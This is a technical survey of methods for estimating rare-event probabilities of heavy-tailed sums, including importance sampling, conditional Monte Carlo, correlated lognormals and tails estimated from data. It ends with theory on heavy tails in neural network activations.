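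Some distributions are hard to sample conditional on a large value, but Hult and Svensson show that other jump distributions also give bounded relative error. One of their samplers multiplies an ordinary draw by a large number proportional to u. It scales only the summand chosen for the jump, unlike the scale change that fails for long sums.

### Bounding the variance without solving for it

Blanchet and Glynn (2008), in *Efficient Rare-Event Simulation for the Maximum of Heavy-Tailed Random Walks*, treat the probability that a walk with negative drift ever rises by more than b. The ideal sampler multiplies the density of each step by the probability of crossing from the new position and divides by the probability of crossing from the old one. These probabilities are unknown, so Blanchet and Glynn substitute the standard asymptotic approximation

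v(b) = min{1, (1/|E[X]|) ∫ P(X > s) ds from b to ∞},

where b is the distance still to climb. Because v is not exact, the new step density needs a normalising constant w(b) = E[v(b - X)], and each step multiplies the weight by w(old distance)/v(new distance). With the corresponding exponential approximation for light tails, the same recipe reproduces Siegmund's tilt.

To prove efficiency, they need a bound on the estimator's second moment from distance b, written s(b). Considering a single step gives the equation

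s(b) = E[ (w(b)/v(b - X)) s(b - X) ],

with s = 1 once the walk has crossed. The equation has no convenient solution, but a bound does not require one. Suppose that a nonnegative function h is at least 1 beyond the level and satisfies

E[ (w(b)/v(b - X)) h(b - X) ] ≤ h(b)

at every distance b before the crossing. Applying the inequality repeatedly, one step at a time, shows that s ≤ h. A function used in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

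Blanchet and Glynn use a constant multiple of v², with a slightly smaller constant beyond the level. The inequality holds far from the level because w(b) - v(b) is small compared with P(X > b), the chance of crossing in one jump. They make it hold everywhere by evaluating v and w as if the level were somewhat further away. The second moment is then at most a constant times v(b)², so the relative error is bounded.

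The theorem covers regularly varying, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull steps, among others. Under further conditions, increasing the shift with b makes the relative error vanish. In a test with one arrival per time unit and service times whose tail was exp(-2√t), the relative error stayed between 2.4 and 3.8 as the probability fell from about 2 × 10^-2 to 4 × 10^-21.

A sampler built on an asymptotic approximation can still give inaccurate estimates at moderate thresholds. Bassamboo and colleagues tested one on a queue whose overflow probabilities they could calculate exactly, using 500,000 runs in each of 18 settings. The exact value lay outside the 95% confidence interval in three settings, while about one would be expected by chance. All three combined the smaller buffer with a tail index of 9 or 19, where the approximation is least accurate.

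### Splitting the event

State-independent sampling becomes efficient again if different parts of the event have their own samplers. In *State-Independent Importance Sampling for Random Walks with Regularly Varying Increments*, Murthy, Juneja and Blanchet (2012) split P(Sn > u) into a dominant part, where at least one summand reaches u, and a residual part, where none does. They estimate each part separately.

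For the dominant part, they choose one summand at random, draw it conditional on reaching u, and draw the others from the original distribution. This is the jump sampler that, used alone, returns essentially the first-order rule. For the residual part, they truncate the summands at u and tilt them exponentially with

θ = -ln(n P(X > u)) / u.

Truncation does no harm here because the tilted sampler estimates only the residual probability, the part that the jump sampler misses. Its weights are at most a constant times n P(X > u), so the second moment is at most that bound times the residual probability, which is negligible compared with n P(X > u).

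The combined estimator has vanishing relative error for regularly varying summands with mean zero and tail index α > 1, even as the number of summands n grows. The threshold must exceed n^(1/2+ε) if the variance is finite and n^(1/α+ε) if it is infinite. Murthy and colleagues regard state-independent methods as easy to design when n is fixed.

For a walk with no time limit, the new method divides time into blocks whose lengths grow geometrically, chooses a block at random, and splits the event of a first crossing in that block into parts. The step distributions vary with the block and the part of the event, but not with the walk's position. This does not contradict the negative theorem, which concerns a single sampler with identically distributed steps.

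When α is below 2, the increments have infinite variance and the expected crossing time is infinite even among walks that do cross, so a run of the ideal zero-variance sampler would take infinitely long on average. For α between 1.5 and 2, Murthy and colleagues choose early blocks more often and obtain bounded relative error with an expected number of steps proportional to u. For α below 1.5, they prove that no choice of blocks and probabilities in their framework keeps both the variance and the expected running time finite.

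### A Markov chain inside the rare event

Gudmundsson and Hult (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Computing Rare-Event Probabilities*, use a Gibbs sampler to sample from the ideal distribution itself. The sampler starts from any n values whose sum exceeds u. It then redraws one summand at a time, holding the others fixed and conditioning on the total staying above u. The chain's long-run distribution is that of the summands given the rare event.

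Samples from inside the event do not directly reveal its probability. Gudmundsson and Hult recover it from the largest summand Mn, since

P(Sn > u) = P(Mn > u) / P(Mn > u | Sn > u).

The numerator follows directly from P(X > u), and the chain estimates the denominator as the fraction of its states in which some summand exceeds u. For one draw from the ideal distribution, the resulting estimate of 1/p has relative variance p/P(Mn > u) - 1. A short proof shows that this tends to zero as u grows for every subexponential distribution. The relative variance is about 0.08 for two standard lognormals at u = 133. For the ten lognormals with log-variance 0.1 at u = 16, it exceeds 10^11, because almost none of the states with a sum above 16 contain a summand above 16.

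Successive states of the chain are dependent, so the number of steps also matters. Gudmundsson and Hult prove that the chain converges geometrically from any starting point, but the constant in their proof is p/n!. For p = 10^-9 and n = 5 it is about 10^-11, too small to guarantee a practical speed. Their experiments are more encouraging. For five variables with tail (1 + x)^(-2) and p = 2 × 10^-9, batches of 500,000 single-variable updates gave estimates with a standard deviation of 7 × 10^-14. In the same running time, the Dupuis–Leder–Wang sampler gave 2.15 × 10^-12 with 100,000 draws per batch. The calculated figure for the Asmussen–Kroese estimator is about 3 × 10^-15 for 100,000 draws, so conditional Monte Carlo is still much more precise on this problem.

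The results for sums with a random number of terms are less convincing. In one test, the chain's average estimate was 1.149 × 10^-2, with a batch standard deviation of only 0.004 × 10^-2, while importance sampling gave 1.087 × 10^-2 and crude Monte Carlo 1.089 × 10^-2. The first-order rule supports the two lower values once the contribution of the ordinary summands is added, so the chain's estimate is nearly 6% too high.

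### Published comparisons

Dupuis and colleagues compared their sampler with conditional Monte Carlo and a refined version of hazard-rate twisting on sums with a geometric number of terms. In a test with α = 1.5, an average of two terms and a probability of 2 × 10^-12, the standard errors after 20,000 draws were about 0.03% for their sampler, 0.5% for conditional Monte Carlo and 9% for hazard-rate twisting. Across all their tests, conditional Monte Carlo's standard errors were roughly 8 to 130 times as large as their sampler's.

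Most of that gap comes from how the methods treat N. Their sampler draws N = n with probability proportional to n P(N = n), which favours long sums by the right amount. The conditional estimator they used lacks the control variate that Asmussen and Kroese added in 2006, and the variation of N alone accounts for its 0.5% error. With the control variate, conditional Monte Carlo is the more accurate method. For α = 0.5, the published error of the Dupuis–Leder–Wang sampler would be about 0.003% when scaled to ten million draws. With the same number of draws, the 95% half-width of conditional Monte Carlo with the control variate is less than a fifth of that. For fixed n, Dupuis and colleagues found that the two methods sometimes perform similarly.

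Murthy and colleagues compared several methods on the waiting time in a queue that is busy half the time, with service-time tail (1 + t)^(-2.5) and 10,000 runs per estimate. The waiting time has the same distribution as a geometric sum of Pareto variables with α = 1.5, so its tail is easy to calculate. The table adds the calculated values and gives standard errors in brackets.

| Method | u = 100 | u = 10,000 |
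|---|---|---|
| Calculated value | 1.04 × 10^-3 | 1.000 × 10^-6 |
| Murthy and colleagues | 9.75 × 10^-4 (0.4%) | 9.98 × 10^-7 (0.14%) |
| Blanchet and Glynn | 1.08 × 10^-3 (0.6%) | 9.98 × 10^-7 (0.21%) |
| Dupuis and colleagues | 1.05 × 10^-3 (0.5%) | 9.91 × 10^-7 (0.30%) |
| Asmussen–Kroese, no control variate | 1.20 × 10^-3 (1.2%) | 9.98 × 10^-7 (0.70%) |

The splitting method has the smallest standard errors at both thresholds, but its estimate at u = 100 is more than 6% too low, or about 16 standard errors. It is below 9.84 × 10^-4, the probability that one of the Pareto variables exceeds 100 by itself. The Asmussen–Kroese entry is about 15% too high. Blanchet and Glynn's own paper lists 6.0 × 10^-4 for that entry and 5.5 × 10^-4 for their method, about half the values in the table, so at least some of these discrepancies probably come from coding or transcription errors.

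In a separate test on sums of 1,000 variables, the splitting method gave an estimate of 1.29 × 10^-8 with a standard error of 0.5%. Transform inversion gave a reference value of 1.25 × 10^-8, about six standard errors lower. Murthy and colleagues reported both numbers but compared the methods only by their relative errors.

### What each method must know about the tail

| Method | Quantities to compute | Draws to make |
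|---|---|---|
| Hazard-rate twisting | P(X > x) for any x | from the tail P(X > x)^(1-θ) |
| Dupuis–Leder–Wang mixture | P(X > x) for any x, and α | X, and X given X > c for any c |
| Scaling mixture | density of X | X |
| Blanchet–Glynn | integral of the tail, and w | steps reweighted by v |
| Splitting, fixed n | P(X > u), and the constant for the truncated tilt | X, X given X ≥ u, and truncated tilted X |
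| Gibbs sampler | P(X > u) | X given X > c for any c |
| Asmussen–Kroese | P(X > x) for any x | X |

The Asmussen–Kroese estimator and the scaling mixture use the simplest draws, but the first needs a formula for the tail and the second needs one for the density. The Gibbs sampler needs only one tail probability, P(X > u). When a single big jump causes the event, this probability is about p/n, so estimating it by counting draws of X would take about n times as many draws as estimating p by counting draws of the sum.

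## Better estimators, dependent summands and the border with light tails, 2009 to 2026

The Asmussen–Kroese estimator nearly solves the problem for a fixed number of independent summands with a known, very heavy tail. Later researchers improved it slightly in that setting. They also studied correlated summands, lighter tails and tails known only from data. In these cases, the choice of method can change the number of draws needed by many orders of magnitude.

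### Sharper versions of the conditional estimator

Asmussen and Kortschak, who found how fast the estimator's relative error vanishes, also improved the estimator. When the summands have finite variance, most of the remaining error comes from ordinary fluctuations in S(n-1), the sum of the simulated values. A slightly larger S(n-1) leaves the last summand slightly less to add, which raises the estimate Z by about n f(u) times the difference, where f is the density. The mean of S(n-1) is known, so Asmussen and Kortschak subtract this effect:

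Z' = Z - n f(u) (S(n-1) - E[S(n-1)]).

For the sum of two variables with tail (1 + x)^(-3), at a probability of one in a billion, their formulas give a relative variance of 4.3 × 10^-6 without the correction and 1.5 × 10^-7 with it. The correction also works for Weibull tails with a shape parameter below the critical value of 0.585. It fails for power tails with infinite variance, so they construct a separate estimator for α between 1 and 2.

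The extra precision has little practical value, because the same expansion leads to a formula that needs no simulation:

P(Sn > u) ≈ n P(X > u) + n f(u) E[S(n-1)].

In this example, the formula is wrong by about four parts in a million. The corrected estimator would need about 10,000 draws to be as accurate.

In *Improving the Asmussen–Kroese-Type Simulation Estimators*, Ghamami and Ross shorten the simulation for summands that cannot be negative. They draw the values one at a time and stop at the first step R where the sum so far plus the largest value so far, M_R, exceeds u. Any later summand larger than M_R will then carry the total over the threshold. The estimator therefore needs only the probability that the last summand exceeds M_R and is the largest of the n - R values still to come. Multiplied by n, this is

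n [1 - P(X ≤ M_R)^(n-R)] / (n - R).

The change can only lower the variance, but in most of their tests it did so by less than 2%.

They achieved much larger gains for sums with a random number of terms N. Each run uses the same simulated values to estimate P(Sn > u) for every n up to some limit, and weights the results by P(N = n). In one test, the summands had a Weibull tail with shape 0.75, and the sum exceeded the threshold with probability 5.2 × 10^-4. The Asmussen–Kroese estimator with a control variate had a variance of 3.6 × 10^-4, not much lower than the 5.2 × 10^-4 of crude Monte Carlo. The new method reduced the variance to 4.3 × 10^-7 and took about four times as long per run.

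Hult, Juneja and Murthy (2016), in *Exact and Efficient Simulation of Tail Probabilities of Heavy-Tailed Infinite Series*, extend the estimator to weighted sums a1 X1 + a2 X2 + ... with infinitely many terms. They draw a random n with probability p_n, which avoids the bias of stopping after a fixed number of terms. They then use conditional Monte Carlo to estimate how much the nth term changes the tail probability, and divide the result by p_n. The expected value of this ratio is the sum of the changes from all the terms, which equals the tail probability of the whole series. The relative error vanishes for tail indices α above 2 if the weights fall fast enough and p_n is proportional to a_n^α + a_n/u^r, with r > 1. The term a_n^α is proportional to the chance that the nth term makes the big jump.

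### Calculating the largest summand separately

The split that Murthy and colleagues used for importance sampling can also take the single-jump part of the probability out of the simulation altogether. If the summands are positive and Mn is the largest of them, then

P(Sn > u) = P(Mn > u) + P(Sn > u, Mn ≤ u).

For independent summands, P(Mn > u) is exactly 1 - P(X ≤ u)^n. For two variables with tail 1/(1 + x) and u = 98, it is 0.0201, while the probability that the sum exceeds u is 0.0209. Simulation is needed only for the difference, which is about 4% of the total, so a 25% error in that part is a 1% error in the total.

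Cossette and colleagues build an estimator for dependent summands on this identity. The sum can exceed u only if the largest summand exceeds u/n. For each i in turn, they draw all the summands from their joint distribution, given that X_i lies between u/n and u. They set I_i to 1 if the sum exceeds u and X_i is the largest summand, and to 0 otherwise. The estimate is

P(Mn > u) + Σ P(u/n < X_i ≤ u) I_i.

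In the example above, its relative variance is 0.018, close to the 0.013 of the Asmussen–Kroese estimator, even though it simulates the second part by counting.

The method requires a formula for P(Mn > u) and a way to draw the summands when one of them lies in a given range. Cossette and colleagues have both because they model the dependence with Archimedean copulas, which use a single function to build a joint distribution from the individual ones. In some of these models, several summands tend to become large together, so the simulated part remains a fixed share of the total, however high the threshold. Even so, most of their estimators have bounded relative error.

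The identity helps little when the sum grows large without a big jump, as with the ten lognormals with log-variance 0.1, because it leaves nearly the whole problem unsolved.

### Correlated lognormals

Financial models often use correlated lognormals, exp(Y1), ..., exp(Yn), where the Y's are jointly normal. Asmussen and Rojas-Nandayapa proved in 2008 that the first-order rule, which here approximates the tail probability of the sum by adding the individual tail probabilities, still holds as u → ∞, provided that no two of the most variable summands are perfectly correlated. But the Asmussen–Kroese estimator can become nearly useless when the summands are correlated.

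The sum of two standard lognormals whose underlying normal variables, Y1 and Y2, have correlation 0.9 exceeds u = 133 with probability of about 9 × 10^-6. A typical simulated value is Y1 = 0, which makes the first summand 1, so the second must exceed 132. Y2 then has conditional mean 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.44, so it would have to lie 11 standard deviations above its mean, and the estimator returns 4 × 10^-29 for this draw. Nearly all of the probability comes from the rare draws in which Y1 is already around 4.

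Asmussen, Blanchet and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient simulation of tail probabilities of sums of correlated lognormals*, use importance sampling instead. Their simpler method divides the whole covariance matrix by 1 - θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and so makes every Y more variable. With n summands, the weight is

(1 - θ)^(-n/2) exp(-θr²/2),

where r is the distance of Y from its mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for the correlations. This is exponential tilting applied to r², which is light-tailed even though the summands are not. Setting θ so that the mean of the sum equals u makes the estimator logarithmically efficient, but the relative variance may grow like u^(1/4) (ln u)^(n/2+1). For ten summands, the logarithmic factor is a sixth power.

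The other method of Asmussen and colleagues splits the probability into P(Mn > u), where Mn is the largest summand, and a remainder, as Juneja did for independent summands in 2007. To estimate P(Mn > u), they choose an index i with probability proportional to P(X_i > u), draw X_i conditional on X_i > u, and draw the other summands given X_i. They then record the sum of the individual tail probabilities divided by the number of summands above u. They estimate the remainder by variance scaling. The combined estimator has vanishing relative error. They tune both methods by cross-entropy.

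Kortschak and Hashorva (2014), in *Efficient simulation of tail probabilities for sums of log-elliptical risks*, repair the conditional estimator by holding fixed independent normal variables from which the Y's are built, rather than the other summands. In the example, Y1 = 0.9 Y2 + 0.44 W, where W is standard normal and independent of Y2. They simulate W and let Y2 vary, so both summands rise together. For W = 0, exp(Y2) + exp(0.9 Y2) exceeds 133 when Y2 exceeds 4.39. Doubling the probability of that event to include the case where X1 is larger gives 1.1 × 10^-5, close to the true value. Each draw requires solving an equation numerically. The relative error vanishes if the correlations stay below some limit less than 1.

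Blanchet and Rojas-Nandayapa (2011), in *Efficient Simulation of Tail Probabilities of Dependent Random Variables*, also condition on part of the normal vector. They simulate the vector's direction and calculate exactly the probability that its length is large enough. Kortschak and Hashorva modify this method too, so that its relative error grows only like √(ln ln u).

Both groups tested their methods on ten lognormals with log-means -9, -8, ..., 0 and log-variances 1, 2, ..., 10. The table gives the relative error of one draw at u = 500,000, where the probability p is about 2 × 10^-5. The crude Monte Carlo values are 1/√p.

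| Estimator | Correlation 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 236 | 235 | 219 |
| Asmussen–Kroese, other summands fixed | 0.0025 | 12.5 | 108.5 |
| Variance scaling | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Split at the largest summand, tuned | 0.045 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Direction simulated, modified version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Asmussen–Kroese, normal variables fixed | 0.0044 | 0.064 | 0.35 |

The last two rows are from Kortschak and Hashorva, who also reran the tuned split and got lower errors of 0.013, 0.63 and 1.5. After accounting for computing time, they found their repaired estimator 33 times as efficient as the tuned split at correlation 0.4 and 5 times as efficient at 0.9.

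These are fairly easy cases for the first-order rule because the tenth lognormal is much more variable than the others. The rule gives 1.79 × 10^-5, which is within about 1% of the simulated values at correlations 0 and 0.4 but 14% too low at 0.9. For the two lognormals in the earlier example, which are equally variable, its estimate is too low by a factor of nine.

The tuned version of variance scaling gave the most misleading result. With ten million draws at correlation 0 and u = 500,000, Kortschak and Hashorva obtained an estimate of 1.67 × 10^-5 with a reported standard error of less than 0.1%, while the more precise methods gave about 1.80 × 10^-5. The tenth lognormal alone exceeds the threshold with probability 1.66 × 10^-5, so the tuning had probably concentrated the draws on that summand's jump and left out jumps by the ninth. At u = 20,000, the same method's estimate was more than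 three times too high. Kortschak and Hashorva warn against trusting its standard error.

### Where tilting wins

Heavy-tail estimators also have trouble with light tails. Asmussen, Hashorva and colleagues (2017), in *Tail Asymptotics of Light-Tailed Weibull-Like Sums*, study summands with tails close to exp(-x^k), where k > 1. The likeliest way for such a sum to reach u is in equal shares of u/n, so up to slowly changing factors its tail probability is

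p ≈ exp(-n(u/n)^k).

They prove that exponential tilting is logarithmically efficient here with n fixed, a case for which Asmussen, Binswanger and Højgaard knew of no published proof in 2000. Tilting with θ = k(u/n)^(k-1) gives each summand a mean of about u/n, and the second moment of the estimator is then at most M(θ)^n exp(-θu) p. On a logarithmic scale, M(θ)^n is exp(n(k - 1)(u/n)^k) and exp(-θu) is exp(-nk(u/n)^k). Their product is exp(-n(u/n)^k), which matches p on that scale, so the second moment falls as fast as p².

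The Asmussen–Kroese estimator does not meet this standard. With two summands, draws with X1 near u/2 contribute about exp(-3(u/2)^k) to the second moment, as they do for heavy Weibull tails. For light tails this equals p^(3/2), whereas the second moment is p for crude Monte Carlo and p² for an efficient method.

Efficiency starts to fall before the tail becomes light. For two Weibull summands, the second moment falls like p² up to the critical shape k = 0.585. Between that shape and k = 1, the exponent of p is 3 · 2^(-k), which decreases from 2 to 3/2. It stays at 3/2 for every lighter Weibull tail.

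More summands make the estimator worse. Applying the same argument to the case where all n - 1 simulated values are near u/n shows that the exponent for a light Weibull tail is at most 1 + 1/n. For ten summands and p = 10^-9, the relative variance is therefore at least about 10^8, compared with about 10^9 for crude Monte Carlo.

For two summands, one can calculate how well each method performs on the other's problems. The table gives relative variances at probabilities close to one in a billion.

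| Summands | Crude Monte Carlo | Asmussen–Kroese | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail 1/(1 + x) | 10^9 | 8 × 10^-10 | does not exist |
| Exponential | 10^9 | 1,400 | 21 |
| Normal | 10^9 | 6,600 | 7 |

A fair test set needs both heavy-tailed and light-tailed sums, because tilting would look worthless on Pareto sums alone and nearly ideal on normal sums alone. The light-tailed cases should include sums of ten or more terms, since an estimator with a relative variance of 6,600 can still reach 10% accuracy with 660,000 draws.

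### Tails estimated from data

All these methods assume that the distribution of each summand is known. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, study the case where the user has only N observed values of X. The simplest approach simulates sums by drawing from those values with replacement, which assigns zero probability to any value of X above the largest observed.

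For a light-tailed sum, this loss is often harmless, because each summand needs to be only moderately large. For a heavy-tailed sum of n terms, the data must contain a value large enough to make the big jump. Each observation is that large with probability about p/n, so the data set contains about Np/n such values on average. Huang and colleagues prove that if the largest value in the data is too small for the required jump, the estimate misses almost all of the probability.

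The experiments used 10, 50 or 100 summands, probabilities of about 10^-5, 10^-6 and 10^-7, and 100 data sets for each setting, with between a thousand and a hundred million values in each data set. The simulations used ten million or a hundred million draws, so nearly all the error came from the data. The table shows the middle half of the estimates for ten summands and a probability of about 10^-5. The light-tailed inputs are exponential, half-normal and Weibull with shape 2.5, and the Pareto inputs have tail indices of 2.5, 5 and 10.

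| Observed values N | Light-tailed inputs | Pareto inputs | Np/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | range includes the true value | far too low | 0.001 |
| 10^5 | within about 50% | too low | 0.1 |
| 10^6 | mostly within 20% | range barely includes the true value | 1 |

With 100 summands and a probability of about 10^-7, ten thousand values were enough to estimate the light-tailed probabilities to within about 50%. For the two heavier Pareto tails, even a hundred million values were too few, and more than three quarters of the estimates were close to zero. This would be expected, since a data set contains on average 0.1 sufficiently large values, so about nine data sets in ten contain none.

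With the same amount of data, estimates were sometimes worse for the distribution with the lighter tail. For 50 summands, a probability of 10^-5 and 100,000 values, the estimates for Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom were mostly within 50% of the true value. Those for a lognormal with log-variance 1 were nearly all far too low, although its tail is eventually lighter than any power law, including the tail of the t-distribution. This is probably because the t-distributed sum is still close to Gaussian at this probability, while a lognormal sum this rare is already mainly the result of one large summand.

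Bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, did not reliably reveal the problem. For normal inputs and a probability of around 10^-5, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time, even with only 100 observations. They were also about 10,000 times as wide as the probability, which made the estimate's imprecision obvious. But for the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the intervals missed the true value far too often whenever the data set had fewer than ten million values.

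Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest observations usually helped, but the result depended on how many of them the fit used. For a target of 5.7 × 10^-8 and a million observations, a maximum-likelihood fit to the top 0.5% produced intervals that contained the true value in 97% of repetitions. A fit to the top 5% produced much narrower intervals that never contained it. The generalised Pareto only approximates the tail of a t-distribution, and more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

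Huang and colleagues recommend first checking whether the data are heavy-tailed. In their tests, the moment estimator, a standard estimator of tail heaviness, correctly detected heavy tails with as few as 10,000 values, although it could not reliably rank the heavy-tailed distributions by severity. If the tail is heavy, they advise collecting well over n/p values or allowing for an estimate that may be far too low. But n/p values are enough to form 1/p separate sums, about one of which will exceed the threshold. For these problems, estimating the input distribution therefore takes about as much data as counting the rare event directly.

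## What theory says about the tails of neural network activations, 2018 to 2026

Whether a neural network's activations have heavy or light tails depends on which quantities are random. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a weight w1 and the result by a weight w2. If both weights equal 1 and x is standard normal, the output is standard normal and exceeds 6 with probability 10^-9. If x equals 1 and the weights are independent standard normals, the output has the same mean and variance but exceeds 6 with probability 3.7 × 10^-4.

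Random weights describe a network before training, when a program has just drawn them from a Gaussian distribution, and a Bayesian neural network before it is fitted to data. A deployed model has fixed weights and receives random inputs, so results about random weights do not establish how often it produces a dangerous output. They do show how depth can produce a heavy tail and how far out the tail may begin.

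### How random layers fatten tails

A product of ℓ independent standard normal weights reaches a large value x most easily when every factor is about x^(1/ℓ). Each factor reaches that size with probability of roughly exp(-x^(2/ℓ)/2), so the product exceeds x with probability of roughly

exp(-(ℓ/2) x^(2/ℓ)).

One factor gives a Gaussian tail, two give an exponential tail, and three or more give a tail heavier than every exponential.

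Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum g = w1 h1 + ... + wn hn of the previous layer's values, then applies an activation function. Given those values, g is exactly normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the vector (h1, ..., hn). At each layer, g is therefore a new normal variable multiplied by the random length of the previous layer's vector.

In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2019), Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues proved that the units in layer ℓ are sub-Weibull with parameter ℓ/2. A variable is sub-Weibull with parameter θ if P(|X| > x) ≤ a exp(-b x^(1/θ)) for some positive a and b, so θ = 1/2 gives a Gaussian tail bound and θ = 1 an exponential one. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights and an activation function that grows linearly in at least one direction, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values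 with zero. If the function is bounded, as tanh is, the units after activation are sub-Gaussian.

The proof tracks the moments through the layers. For a normal variable, (E|X|^k)^(1/k) grows like √k. Multiplying independent variables multiplies these quantities, so each layer adds 1/2 to θ, the exponent of k. Units in the same layer are dependent, and Vladimirova and colleagues handle this by showing that the covariances of the units' powers are never negative.

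A sub-Weibull bound is only an upper bound on the tail, so even a constant satisfies it for every θ. *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard, 2021) added a matching lower bound. It proved that, for ReLU networks of any finite width, the tail in layer ℓ lies between two functions of the form exp(-x^(2/ℓ) l(x)), where l changes more slowly than any power of x. Units from the third layer onwards are therefore heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

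The 2021 theorem also covers non-Gaussian weights. If the weights in each layer have tails like exp(-x^β), the values of 1/β add up across layers. With Laplace weights (β = 1), the second layer already has a heavy tail, like exp(-√x).

### Where the heavy tail begins

To illustrate the theorem, Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues simulated a 100-layer ReLU network whose width fell from 1,000 units in the first layer to 10 in the last. They used one fixed input with 10,000 random entries, drew the weights 100,000 times, and plotted the tails for layers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100. The tails grew heavier with depth, and the curve for layer 100, whose theoretical parameter is 50, was extremely flat.

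The tail parameter ℓ/2 does not depend on width, but width does affect the tail at probabilities large enough to simulate. In *Sub-Weibull distributions*, Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019) estimated θ for ten-layer networks with 1, 3 or 10 units per layer, again drawing 100,000 sets of weights. They fitted θ to the largest 1,000 values, which correspond to probabilities between 10^-2 and 10^-5. The estimates agreed with ℓ/2 for one unit per layer and fell towards 1/2, the Gaussian value, for wider layers.

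A calculation for two layers without an activation function shows why. Let the first layer have n units, and let q be their mean square divided by its expected value. For the second-layer unit to exceed x standard deviations, either its own weights must be unusually large or q must be. Up to slowly changing factors, the probability of a given combination is

exp(-n(q - 1 - ln q)/2) × exp(-x²/(2q)).

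When x is much smaller than √n, larger values of q are too improbable to add much to the tail, so it stays close to Gaussian. The exponential tail that the theorem predicts for layer 2 appears only when x is around √n or larger. For n = 1,000 this is about 32 standard deviations, where the probability is around 10^-164, too small for any simulation or deployment to reach.

### Depth, width and lognormal size

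Many wide layers can still fatten the tail at ordinary probabilities, because each one makes the overall size of the activations vary slightly. In a ReLU network with n units per layer and weights of variance 2/n, each layer multiplies the squared length of the activation vector by

(2/n) [ReLU(g1)² + ... + ReLU(gn)²],

where the g's are independent standard normals. The mean of this factor is 1 and its variance is 5/n. The factors for different layers are independent, so their logarithms add up to something close to a normal variable.

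In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved that, for a wide class of weight distributions, the logarithm of the squared length is approximately normal with mean -β/2 and variance β, where β is about 5 times the sum of 1/width over the layers. In a network of constant width, this is 5 × depth/width. The same law applies to the network's gradients at the start of training, which they studied because gradients that are far too large or too small can make training fail.

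If the width goes to infinity at fixed depth, the length stops varying and the units become Gaussian. If the depth goes to infinity at fixed width, the typical length shrinks towards zero, even though the mean squared length does not change. The lognormal law describes networks whose depth and width grow in proportion.

A single unit's value is then a standard normal variable multiplied by a lognormal variable. The table uses this product to calculate the probability that the value exceeds 4.26 or 6 standard deviations.

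| Threshold | Infinite width (Gaussian) | Depth/width = 0.01 | Depth/width = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.26 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 7.7 × 10^-4 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10^-10 | 7.7 × 10^-8 | 7.0 × 10^-5 |

At a ratio of 0.01, the Gaussian approximation is too low by a factor of about 4 at the first threshold and about 80 at the second. Hanin and Nica's general error bound is far too loose to guarantee such small probabilities. But for 100 layers of width 1,000, the logarithm of the size has a skewness of only about -0.009, which would change the last column by a few per cent.

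The same formula helps explain the 100-layer experiment. The two layers before layer 3 have 1,000 and 990 units, so β is only 0.01. A threshold that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1.0 × 10^-5 is exceeded at layer 3 with probability 1.4 × 10^-5. At layer 100, β is about 2.1 and the size typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. The tail of layer 3 is therefore practically Gaussian at every probability the experiment could measure, while the flat curve for layer 100 is a real effect of depth and narrow layers.

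Most modern networks are residual, meaning that each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, Li, Nica and Roy (2021) found that such a network's output is approximately a lognormal number times a Gaussian vector. If the input and the new result have equal weight, the main part of β falls from 5 times depth/width to 2.25 times depth/width, and correlations between layers add to β. In their simulations, the Gaussian approximation was already noticeably wrong at a depth/width ratio of 0.1. Their theorem for ordinary residual networks depends on an unproved conjecture about the directions of the activation vectors, though a variant with random signs does not need it.

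Every output shares the same lognormal factor, so the outputs tend to be large together. Layer normalisation, which language models apply throughout, removes this factor by dividing each activation vector by its own length, up to a constant factor. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues remark that normalisation does not affect the tails. This is true if it subtracts and divides by fixed constants, but the divisor in layer normalisation grows with the activations. If the layer after normalisation has independent Gaussian weights, its units before activation are exactly Gaussian again, however many layers came before.

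### Fixed weights and random inputs

Once training has fixed the weights, the network is an ordinary function f, and the tail of its output depends on the inputs and on how steep f is. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if

|f(x) - f(y)| ≤ K ‖x - y‖ for all x and y,

so its slope never exceeds K. Networks built from a finite number of linear layers and ReLU or tanh functions have this property.

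If the input z is a vector of independent standard normals, then |f(z)| is at most |f(0)| + K‖z‖. The length ‖z‖ has a Gaussian tail, so the output is sub-Gaussian. A standard inequality gives a sharper bound that does not depend on the number of inputs:

P(f(z) > E[f(z)] + t) ≤ exp(-t²/(2K²)).

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved the more general result that a Lipschitz function of a light-tailed variable is light-tailed. The paper studies normalising flows, which generate data by passing random noise through an invertible network. If the noise is Gaussian and the network is Lipschitz, the model cannot reproduce heavy-tailed data. In one test, the estimated tail coefficient, which is larger for heavier tails, was 0.81 for the data but 0.15 for both the noise and the trained model's output.

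*Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) extends the result on bounded slopes from the broad tail class to the parameters that describe how fast the tail falls. In one dimension, for example, if a function and its inverse are both Lipschitz, the size of the output lies between two fixed multiples of the size of the input, up to an additive constant. A tail like exp(-x²) can then become exp(-cx²) for some positive constant c, but never exp(-x).

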